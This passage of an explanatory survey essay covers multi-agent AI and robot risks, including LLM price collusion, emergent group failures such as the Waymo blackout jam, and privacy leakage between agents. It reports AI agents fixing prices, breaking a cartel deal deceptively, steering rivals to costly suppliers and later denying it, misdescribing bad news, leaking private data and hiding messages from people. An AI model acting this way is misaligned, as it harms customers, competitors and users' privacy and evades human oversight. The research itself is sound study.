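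The result worried regulators, but as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so a shop had little reason to use one. Language models need no such training, and some companies, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI for pricing.

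Fish and colleagues therefore put language models into a market very like Calvano's. Each of two firms has its own agent set prices for 300 periods. The agents receive past prices and their own sales and profits, and write notes for their next turn. They have no information about how demand works or whether the competitor is a computer, and they can't send messages. The researchers prompt them to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion.

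In one experiment, GPT-4 set prices under two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One prompt repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profit. The other stated that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the one that stressed profit. With that prompt, profits came close to those of a monopoly, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly level.

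Even with the prompt about undercutting, which produced more competition, firms earned an average profit of 28.6 each per period. The experiment's demand formula implies a competitive profit of about 22.3 and a monopoly profit of about 33.7, so the profit gain was roughly 0.55, or a little over halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Avoiding a price war therefore seems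 to be part of the explanation, though probably not all of it.

The agents also responded to each other's prices. When a competitor cut its price by 1, an agent with the profit prompt lowered its next price by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.02 for an agent with the other prompt. This resembles the punishments that Calvano's programs learned, but is milder.

Collusion between pricing agents is hard to prevent by rewording their instructions. Fish and colleagues told the agents that early profit is better than late profit, which should weaken the threat of future punishment, but prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Asking the model about the risk doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, so a seller who asked the same question could still overcharge customers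 without meaning to.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, and the result held up. The average price was 1.79, compared with about 1.47 under competition and 1.93 under a monopoly, according to their formula. If both firms charged exactly 1.79, their profit gain would be about 0.9.

Agents that can send messages don't have to rely on prices alone to coordinate. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under false names. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the others agreed,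 and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol finished first with about $7,400, and TechFeed reports about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

Models have also colluded on prices in other tests. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers in which every model tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices.

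Rivalry and collusion can occur in the same simulation. Futurism reports that Claude, running a simulated vending machine, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, which harmed customers. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which harmed the owners of the other machines, and months later in simulated time it denied having done so.

### What machines owe each other's principals

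*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) proposes an ethic for machines that have different owners but share public space, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots. Under this ethic, a machine should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if there are problems. Loke bases this on Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, and "cooperate first" seems to be such a rule.

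Loke also suggests a question to guide the machine's choice, "What action would I want all of us to take?" Loke calls this the K-question and contrasts it with the usual question in game theory, "What action would be best for me, given what the others do?"

The Stag Hunt, a standard example in game theory, shows why this can help. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is worth more than a rabbit, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate settles for a rabbit, so both may end up with rabbits. Both "cooperate first" and the K-question lead them to the stag. If a rabbit were worth more than half a stag, hunters following "cooperate first" would still go after the stag, but hunters using the K-question would hunt rabbits.

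Suppose a delivery robot meets a competitor's robot where the pavement is wide enough for only one, and the competitor's robot asks it to give way. The table shows how many seconds each robot might lose, with the first robot's loss first.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 60 and 60 | 20 and 0 |
| Robot goes | 0 and 20 | 120 and 120 |

Under "cooperate first", a robot that meets a competitor's robot on a narrow pavement should wait. The K-question, which compares everyone waiting with everyone going, leads to the same choice. But if the competitor's robot follows the same ethic, both wait and each loses a minute, much as the vacuum cleaner and the arm each stopped for the other. To cooperate here, one robot has to wait while the other goes, unlike in a stag hunt, where the hunters cooperate by doing the same thing.

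The K-question works better if the robots apply it to rules instead of single actions. Both robots could want every robot to follow the rule that whichever arrives second waits. If each arrives second half the time, it loses only 10 seconds per meeting on average. Loke allows for this, and suggests that robots could download a city's cooperation rules and would need a certificate before using its streets. The shared rule then largely determines how the robots behave, and a robot's goodwill matters mainly because it makes the robot follow the rule.

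A competitor could also take advantage by programming its robot never to wait. A robot that always gives way would then lose 20 seconds at every meeting, or more than half an hour over 100 meetings a day, and the more considerate company's customers would get their parcels late. Loke admits that a cooperative machine can lose out in this way. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues paired an agent with the profit prompt and one with the undercutting prompt in their pricing experiments, the undercutting agent earned more.

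If a competitor's robot never gives way, it would be better for the robot that meets it to wait, record the incident and leave the penalty to the city. If neither gives way, both lose two minutes, and pedestrians have to squeeze past them. Certification therefore has a practical purpose, because a company that plays fair needs some assurance that its competitors will too.

A more serious problem arises when sellers ask the K-question. If "all of us" means the sellers, they would want everyone to charge the monopoly price. Following an ethic meant to prevent rivalry would then lead them to collude. Loke, who was writing about shared streets, warns that the right answer depends on the setting. Still, the ethic needs to take into account people outside the group, such as customers and pedestrians. Loke leaves open whether machines could answer the K-question adequately for groups that include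 humans.

When the ethic covers outsiders, machines owe fairly little to each other's principals. A machine should give true information when a shared task depends on it and shouldn't obstruct others to gain an advantage, but it doesn't have to protect a competitor from competition. By this standard, Claude wronged the other owners when it sent their machines to expensive suppliers. Sol's promise is a stranger case because Sol misled its competitors, but keeping the promise would have meant overcharging customers, who saved one cent a bottle when Sol broke it.

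### An ethical robot with one line changed

Even if designers agreed on how machines should treat each other, a company could still build one that breaks those rules. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how little work this might take. The experiment used two 60 cm humanoid robots in a version of the game where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human and had to choose between two positions on the floor. The other played its assistant and had the correct answer.

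About once a second, the assistant's software evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either position, or pointing at either one. It predicted where each action would leave both robots, scored the result by how far each robot would be from the wrong position, and chose the action with the best score. The three experiments differed only in whose score counted.

In the first experiment, only the human's score counted. The assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct position when the "human" headed for the wrong one, and otherwise stayed out of the way. In the second, only the assistant's own score counted, so it walked to the correct position itself, whatever the "human" did. In the third, the software put a minus sign in front of the human's score. The assistant now pointed to the wrong position whenever the "human" was heading for the right one, though it gained nothing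 by doing so, and did nothing when the "human" was already making a mistake.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed only one line of code to turn a helpful robot into a competitive or harmful one, because all three behaviours use the same abilities, such as predicting what a person will do and knowing what the person wants. The experiments were small, and the "human" was a robot that always followed the assistant's pointing, so they don't show how often real people would be fooled. The finding about the code doesn't depend on how often that happens. It applies most directly to machines that score outcomes in an explicit step, but Fish and colleagues found that a few words in a prompt could also shift a language model's behaviour substantially.

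The same line could determine how a machine treats a competitor's customers. A company could sell a robot arm that helps its owner and any machine of the same brand, but counts the scores of other brands' machines as zero or negative. The owner might never notice, as long as the arm did its job well.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a safeguard in which a robot has to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or a hacker. They conclude that engineering can't prevent the misuse of robots, that preventing it requires regulation and law, and that people bear the responsibility. They still support building ethical robots, but warn that without such laws, these robots could increase the risk of misuse.

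This conclusion fits rivalry better than collusion. When a company makes its robot obstruct a competitor's, somebody has written code to do this, and an investigator can look for it. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, nobody asked for high prices, and the agents exchanged no messages that a court could read. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Klein, who warned that such cases may be very hard to prosecute because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. US officials have begun to reject that excuse. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice told a conference of competition lawyers that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that companies need to understand how their pricing technology works.

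## Harm from groups whose members each behave acceptably

A group of machines can also do harm when none of them competes, lies or colludes. Each machine follows a sensible rule, and the harm comes from their numbers or from how they react to one another.

### Crowding at a hospital entrance

In a hypothetical example, delivery robots arrive at a hospital entrance at random, independently of one another, and each may wait up to two minutes for somebody to collect its parcel. If every robot waits the full two minutes, the average number present is the arrival rate multiplied by the waiting time. At 30 robots an hour, that is 30 × 2/60 = 1.

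The average hides the busy moments. With random arrivals, the number of robots present follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events. If the average is m, then

chance that two or more are present = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

where e is about 2.718. At 30 robots an hour, m is 1 and the chance is about 26%. At 120 an hour, m is 4 and the chance is about 91%.

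Suppose a stretcher can get past three robots at an entrance but not four. If 30 robots arrive an hour, four or more are present about 2% of the time. At 120 an hour, that rises to about 57%, so four times as many robots block the entrance about thirty times as often. Each robot obeys its rule, and a tester who watched any one of them all day would find nothing wrong. If four companies each sent 30 of the 120 robots, each company would see four or more of its own there together only about 2% of the time.

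The remedy also depends on how many robots arrive each hour. At 30 an hour, a timetable could solve the problem, because thirty two-minute visits exactly fill the hour. At 120 an hour, the visits add up to 240 minutes, so no timetable can keep the robots apart, and somebody has to shorten the visits, send fewer robots or open another entrance. Real deliveries would probably also bunch together at lunchtime, making the crowding worse than the formula's estimate.

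### Robotaxis and warehouse robots

In the summer of 2024, robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a self-driving car company, began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park. *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a neighbour, Randol White, who was often woken at night by the noise. White had been glad to have robotaxis next door instead of rowdy baseball crowds, but was frustrated that nobody was in the car park to complain to.

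Waymo said it had taught its cars to honk to avoid collisions, which worked well in the city, but that they honked too often in its own car parks (Hope, 2024, *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking*). A honk can alert a human driver on the street, but the car that came too close in the car park was usually another empty Waymo.

This meets the one-machine test for an interaction concern, since a single robotaxi in an empty car park would have had nothing to honk at. The problem was also hard to fix, and NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the noise continued after at least two software updates. A weaker source, a page on techyes that appears to copy an article from The Verge, describes a chain reaction in a queue outside the car park. One car reversed, the next honked and reversed too, and so on down the line, even though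 backing away from an approaching car is reasonable.

The city's power cut on 20 December 2025 had more serious consequences. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times.

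Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that in March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

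Such a system can fail suddenly, as a rough calculation shows, again with invented rates. If all 70 operators are on duty and each request takes one minute, they can answer 70 requests a minute. When 1,500 cars each request help every 30 minutes, 50 requests arrive per minute and few cars wait. When each car requests help every 20 minutes, 75 arrive per minute and the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, a car waits over four minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction. Each car is only slightly more cautious than before, and a lone car that requested help this often would still get an immediate answer.

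Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars coped fairly well early in the blackout, before the requests piled up, The Voice of San Francisco reports. This suggests that the cause was not a fault shared by all 1,500 cars, such as being unable to handle a dark traffic light. A shared fault would have looked similar from the street, but each car would have stalled even if it had been the only robotaxi in town. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

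Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require an operator to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also considers whether the power cut had stopped all wireless communication. That would have been closer to a shared fault, because even a single car could not have received help. Waymo's account of a backlog makes this explanation less likely, although outsiders have to rely on the company for most of the details.

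Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the supervisors that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

A later incident had more to do with a limitation the cars shared. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes robotaxis that ran out of battery in holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours. An electric car that idles long enough will run out of battery even with no other robotaxis nearby, although each dead car presumably kept the others waiting longer.

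It isn't always possible to tell which kind of failure has occurred. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid of Ocado's automated grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and caused a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports no injuries and damage to less than 1% of the grid. Still, London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that around 800 staff had to leave the building and about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado estimated its losses at 300,000 orders, and Davey put the lost revenue at around £35 million.

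Ocado changed the robots at the site afterwards (Davey, 2021), but its statement on the fire doesn't explain why they collided. If one robot had a faulty brake, the collision was an ordinary breakdown that also involved its neighbours. If all three were working correctly and the system sent them to the same place, it was an interaction effect. Any collision between robots involves at least two, so the number involved isn't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

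### Meaning lost between language-model agents

Software agents can lose information as they pass work along. Suppose each agent in a chain has a 90% chance of keeping a safety warning. The warning would then survive three handoffs about 73% of the time and ten handoffs about 35% of the time. This assumes that no agent restores a missing warning, which is realistic if later agents can't see the original document.

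Huang and colleagues tested a chain like this in the same set of simulations as their price-fixing sellers. One agent, acting as an engineer, interpreted a technical report on a product. A second wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polished it. The second and third agents had no access to the report. GPT-5 then compared the final text with the report and rated the change in meaning from 1 (accurate) to 10 (made up).

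The average scores for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement leaves out an important limit, such as by calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in a pool. Of the 61 changes in meaning the researchers counted, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and only 5 were misrepresentations or inventions. An engineer may reasonably shorten a report and a copywriter may reasonably make a product sound attractive, but someone still needs to check the final text against the report so that a customer doesn't ruin a watch in the sea.

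The experiment doesn't show how much of the change the handoffs caused. Huang and colleagues had no comparison in which one agent wrote the advertisement straight from the report, and advertisements tend to exaggerate anyway. They also scored only the final text, so the meaning could have shifted gradually or all at once, and they did only three runs per product. The experiment in which GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles is better evidence of gradual loss, because accuracy fell over successive versions.

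Agents in a chain may also fail to ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous requests to GPT-4o on its own and to small teams of agents running the same model. In the teams, a planner passed travel requests to booking agents, or a parser turned trading requests into orders for other agents to carry out. The lone model asked for clarification every time, but the teams never did. One planner chose a Springfield, although many American towns have that name, and a trading team treated an unspecified "trade" as an order to buy.

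The teams may not be the only reason for this striking difference. The lone model answered the user directly, whereas the planner had to produce an itinerary, and each agent could send only one message. A single agent with the planner's instructions might also have guessed. Testing one would show whether the team or the instructions caused the difference. In the meantime, it would be sensible to give every agent an explicit way to stop and ask.

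### Roles that are too loose or too rigid

Showing every agent the original request can help prevent meaning from being lost, but it can also lead agents to repeat each other's work. Huang and colleagues had one agent divide a market research report on a coffee shop among three workers, who duplicated more of each other's work when they could also see the user's request. Overlap was particularly high when the job needed only two workers, because the dividing agent gave the third something to do anyway. All 18 runs had some duplication. Some overlap may be worth accepting when safety is at stake, since duplicated research mostly wastes money, while a missing warning can injure someone.

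Groups can also fail to agree. Huang and colleagues had three agents, representing communities with different customs, plan a festival over ten rounds. One wanted silence at midday, while another wanted a performance then. Without a mediator, only one of three runs reached the researchers' threshold for agreement, and only sporadically. When the agent that summarised the discussion also suggested compromises, all three runs reached the threshold early and stayed above it. However, the same agent also scored the level of agreement, so it was partly judging its own suggestions.

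Another team of agents traded shares for a user who had given it initial instructions, such as never to sell. Protecting the user's money took priority over following those instructions. As bad news arrived, the team changed course early in only 1 of 12 runs. The analyst described pessimistic news as neutral, and the planner held on to falling shares. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a single agent would be just as slow to change course, so the result may have little to do with working as a team.

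It isn't always better for an agent to be flexible about its role. In a simulated warehouse, one agent picked items from the shelves and another packed them. The packer worked faster and lost points whenever it was idle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over some of the picking in 9 of 10 runs, while with GPT-4o mini it always kept to its role. The researchers counted every departure from a role as a failure, although a human manager might welcome an idle packer's help. Such a departure would matter more if the packer also had to check the picker's work, because nobody independent would then check the items the packer picked itself.

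### Estimating how errors travel

When one agent passes work to another, the second may accept an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so errors don't necessarily grow with each handoff. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method that allows for all three outcomes. They contrast it with an earlier method in which a riskier sender can never lower the estimated risk of the receiver's answer.

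Their method starts with a score for the receiver's own uncertainty, b. It then looks at the exchange between the two agents and estimates two adjustments, one for the case where the sender is right (d₀) and one for the case where the sender is wrong (d₁). Since nobody knows yet which case applies, it weights them by the sender's estimated risk of error, r:

receiver's risk = σ(b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁)

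The function σ turns any score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%. If several agents send messages, the method adds their adjustments. The result becomes r for the next agent in the chain.

For example, let b = −1, d₀ = −1 and d₁ = 2, which would fit a receiver that has copied the sender's answer. If the sender's risk is 30%, the total score is −1.1 and the receiver's risk is about 25%. If the sender's risk is 80%, the receiver's risk rises to about 60%. But if the receiver appears to have corrected the sender's mistake, d₁ might be −1 instead, and the receiver's risk would be about 12% even when the sender's risk is 80%.

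Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on teams of four agents that answered school mathematics, medical and general knowledge questions. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong final answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On average, the method scored about 0.05 higher than one that looked only at the last agent and its answer. In chains where each agent saw only the previous agent's message, tracking risk from further back raised the average from 0.631 to 0.655.

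These gains support the idea that the exchange between agents contains useful information, but with a score of 0.655, the method still ranks more than a third of such pairs the wrong way round. The agents ran small Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the questions had known answers the method could learn from. Because the method needs the receiver's answer to estimate the risk, it could help a company decide which answers to check or run again, but couldn't stop an agent from making the mistake. Ganguly and colleagues caution that the adjustments show associations, not causes.

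### Testing the whole group

Tests of single machines miss these harms because other machines create the conditions that cause them. An engineer can check that a robotaxi stops at a dark traffic light, asks for help and follows the reply, and the test will go well if an operator answers within seconds. The engineer has to include the other 1,499 cars asking for help to find out how long the replies take when operators must answer them all.

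Simulations of whole groups can reveal such harms, and some can be simple. A few lines of code would show the crowd at the hospital entrance or the queue for remote operators. Smith's account suggests that the San Francisco jam was foreseeable, since Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that considered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars blocking the road. In 2024, a US government advisory committee also recommended planning for emergencies. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked during smaller outages, so simulating a larger one would have been a natural next step.

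Formal verification goes further by proving that a model of the group can never reach a bad state. For the vacuum cleaner and the arm that each stop when the other comes near, a program can list every combination of positions and movements, along with the possible next steps from each. It will find the combination in which both robots wait forever, which a simulation might miss if it were rare.

Such proofs are difficult because the number of combined states grows very quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can be in 10 states, two robots have 100 combinations and 20 robots have 10²⁰. Engineers can reduce this number by treating identical robots as interchangeable, but the proof still applies only to their model. Even an accurate model of San Francisco's streets would not have predicted the honking if it had left out the car park.

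Language-model agents are harder to verify because they don't follow a short list of rules, so developers mostly have to run the group many times and watch. Three runs per condition, as in several of Huang and colleagues' experiments, can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a team fails in 1% of runs, three runs will miss the failure 97% of the time. A tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

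Someone also has to be able to test the robots as a group. If four companies send robots to the same hospital, each may not know how many the others send. The hospital can count them all, and could let no more than three wait at the entrance at once. That would keep the way clear for stretchers even if nobody had predicted the crowd, though the robots turned away would still need somewhere to wait.

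## Privacy and human oversight when machines talk to each other

A hospital that counts every company's delivery robots knows the total, which no single company knows, and can use it to keep the entrance clear. Machines in a home can also combine their records, which may reveal something the residents would rather keep private.

### What pooled data reveal

Suppose a man lives alone with two robot vacuum cleaners and a robot arm. The first cleaner's floor map labels large objects, and for two weeks it has shown a walking frame beside the bed. The second cleaner's log shows that it now cleans the bedroom in the afternoon because somebody is in there all morning. The arm's camera has recorded several meals that went back to the kitchen half eaten.

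Each record has an innocent explanation. The frame might belong to a visiting relative, the man might have started working nights, and he might dislike the soup. But together they suggest that he is ill. Such maps are realistic. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes maps that a robot can use to work out how close a walking frame is to a bed, or a resident's usual route from chair to bathroom.

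A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the combination adds. Suppose 5% of people like him are seriously ill at any time, and each of the three clues is four times as common in the homes of ill people as in other homes. Each clue then multiplies the odds of illness by four:

odds after three clues = odds before × 4 × 4 × 4

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. One clue raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. All three raise them to 64 to 19, or about 77%. A company that guessed he was ill would usually be wrong with one clue and right with all three. This treats the clues as independent, which they probably aren't. A man with a sprained ankle might also need a frame and stay in bed, so the true probability with all three clues would be lower.

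Data from a single robot can help reveal when a home is empty. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) examined the network traffic of a popular robot vacuum cleaner. The manufacturer had encrypted the contents, but the unencrypted headers still revealed scheduled cleaning, use of the app and removal of the bin. A burglar could use such patterns to work out when people are away. Combining data from several devices makes this inference more reliable. One idle cleaner may be broken, but if nobody has moved a chair, used the app or asked the robot arm for a cup in four days, the home is probably empty.

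A robot's navigation map can reveal private information even if camera images never leave the home. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) tested three kinds of map in 120 simulated indoor scenes, and every trip succeeded with all three. But when an attacker received a slightly altered copy of a map, the chance of matching it to the right scene was 53% for one kind and 97% for another. Removing more detail didn't always make a map harder to match. A bare diagram of which areas connect was easier to match than a map with rescaled coordinates, although this order reversed in a second set of simulated houses. The altered copies came from the original maps and not from a second visit, so the figures don't show how easily a company could recognise a real home months later.

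Some privacy protections barely affect a robot's performance. When a robot had to find an object, Xu and Ayday replaced the object's name with the region where it was. The robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the attacker's score for guessing the type of object fell from a perfect 1 to 0.077.

Language-model agents can pool information by questioning each other. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each agent a table that was harmless on its own. In one example, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links them to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Anyone who combines the tables can see that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is checking himself for one.

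In 119 scenarios, an attacking agent questioned the others. It had a correct plan from the start, so the results are close to a worst case. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents running Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When they also considered what the questioner might do with an answer, they refused 89% to 97%. But they became too suspicious, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%.

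A joint defence balanced privacy and usefulness better. The agents shared a history of questions and answers, and any agent could veto a reply. They blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and still succeeded on 66% to 70% of harmless tasks. In the man's home, though, rival manufacturers would have to show each other what their machines had been answering, which is another way of pooling his data.

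### Whether consent covers the combination

The man accepted each manufacturer's terms separately. He let one company map his home so its robots could clean it, and the other take images so its robotic arm could pick things up. Neither agreement obviously allows anyone to work out that he is ill.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which the information originated. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may be happy to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. By this standard, no one should use a map made for cleaning to assess the man's health, even though he agreed to the map.

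Agreeing to a manufacturer's terms on sharing data with partners means little if people can't foresee what they are consenting to, and European data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed. In *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), smart-home users worried about cameras and microphones, but several doubted that other devices posed a risk. One would rather have had a plug hacked than a camera in the living room. These users didn't realise that data such as indoor temperatures can reveal when people are at home, at work or asleep. People who underestimate what one device can reveal are unlikely to foresee what several can reveal when their data is combined.

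People object to such inferences when they think of them. One participant in *Is it always watching?* (2025) found it creepy that Google knew things she had never told it, and she expected a household robot to infer even more. Images cause wider concern. In the survey for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 66% of participants would not let robots clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with robots capturing clear images of private information.

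It would be better to ask the man to consent specifically to the machines pooling their records. Before they do, he could choose who may combine the records and for what purpose, and each machine should still work if he refuses. He might welcome an alert to his daughter that he seems unwell, but he would not want the same conclusion in an insurer's files.

Visitors haven't agreed to be recorded, and their host can't consent for them. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a paper on robotic companions, treats how to protect bystanders' information as an open research question. This is difficult partly because a robot may need to analyse a guest's face in order to leave that guest out of its records. A simpler remedy would be a button the host presses when guests arrive to stop all the machines from storing images or pooling logs, though the two manufacturers would have to agree on the signal.

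Passers-by in the street have no one to control a robot's recording on their behalf. Winfield and colleagues warn that a swarm of courier robots could build detailed maps of homes and workplaces. They recommend that the robots process images on board, use only the data the job requires, and delete the images as soon as possible.

### How much language-model agents give away

Because language-model agents compose their own messages, they can disclose things that nobody meant them to.

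*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 200 negotiations, each with three to seven agents and up to ten rounds. Every agent had some information it could share and some that could hurt its principal if it got out. The private facts mattered to the outcome, so an agent couldn't ignore them. For example, an electricity company's agent might need a slow timetable because of a fault the company wants to keep secret.

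When GPT-5 agents had to work out what was private, they leaked 35.1% of the private information. When their instructions listed what to protect and the penalties for disclosure, they still leaked 25.0%. Most of that 25.0% was only hinted at, and 5.0 percentage points were disclosed in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% without those instructions and 50.7% with them. GPT-5 judged all the transcripts, including its own, so small differences between models may not mean much.

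Secrecy also had a drawback, since negotiations that met more of their requirements tended to involve more leakage. Even without the list, all the GPT-5 agents agreed on a proposal in only 5.3% of cases. An agent that keeps its principal's reasons secret may seem stubborn to the others.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined where leaks occur, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, half of which included an attack. The typical scenario had 29 sensitive pieces of data, of which the task required only 3. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,979 usable runs. Some runs used one agent, and others used a coordinator that delegated work to other agents.

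Dividing the work among several agents reduced leaks in the final answers from 43.2% of runs with a single agent to 27.2%. But messages between agents contained leaks in 68.8% of runs. Counting final answers, messages and shared memory together, 68.9% of multi-agent runs had a leak, so a reviewer who read only the final answers would miss about three-fifths of the leaking runs.

This definition of a leak is strict because it counts any message containing data that the task doesn't require, even if both agents belong to the same company and no outsider reads it. It suits the man's home, however, because a message from the cleaner to the arm takes his data from one company to another.

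In *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), the same researchers tested whether models are less careful with machines than with people. They gave four models the same private records and privacy rules, but varied the description of the recipient and the format of the reply. The formats included JSON, in which each piece of data has a named field. The table shows how often replies leaked private data.

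| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

The rates are so high because the researchers designed the requests to draw out private data. With ordinary requests, the rate was 12%. In plain text, models leaked more to an agent than to a person. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 pieces of data to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the gap between engineer and agent could easily be chance. So the model may have disclosed more because the setting sounded technical, whether or not the recipient was a machine. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 did not confirm the effect.

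Longer conversations can also increase leakage. Sharma and colleagues simulated conversations between pairs of agents, each given an invented person's memories, such as details of health, money and relationships. They tested seven models as the agent that starts the conversation, in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. One small Qwen3 model leaked about three times as much in six turns as in one, while a larger Qwen3 model leaked about the same amount in both cases. An instruction to respect contextual integrity reduced the small model's leakage over six turns by more than 40%, but didn't help a Llama model that already leaked little.

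Most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two. Checking an agent's opening messages might therefore help more than cutting its conversations short.

Newer models are now in use, and their rates may be quite different. Still, both *MAGPIE* and *Loose Lips* found that telling agents to protect privacy helped only partly. It is safer to give each agent only the data its task requires, since an agent can't leak a diagnosis it never received.

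### Conversations that people cannot follow

Experts in the workshops held by Rousi and colleagues worried about what they called "silent talk", where people might talk with their robots on one level while the robots communicated on another, sharing data without anyone in the home knowing. This can happen without any plan to deceive. In a healthcare example from El Yagoubi and colleagues, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

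Having robots speak ordinary language to each other is a good idea because people nearby can then understand what the machines share about them. Rousi and colleagues imagine robots talking this way while they coordinate care in a nursing home. A man at home might likewise hear one cleaning robot tell another, "He's still in bed, so leave the bedroom until later." He would then know that the machines were tracking his mornings and could tell them to stop.

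But three machines that each sent one sentence every ten seconds would give him 1,080 sentences an hour to read. Even if he read them all, he might not know why the machines acted as they did. A machine that says "I'll do the hall first to keep out of your way" sounds considerate, but it could be following a rule to block the other company's arm. Rousi and colleagues, whose workshop agents were always polite, warn that kind words could disguise harmful aims. Agents may also be able to hide information in messages that look ordinary to people.

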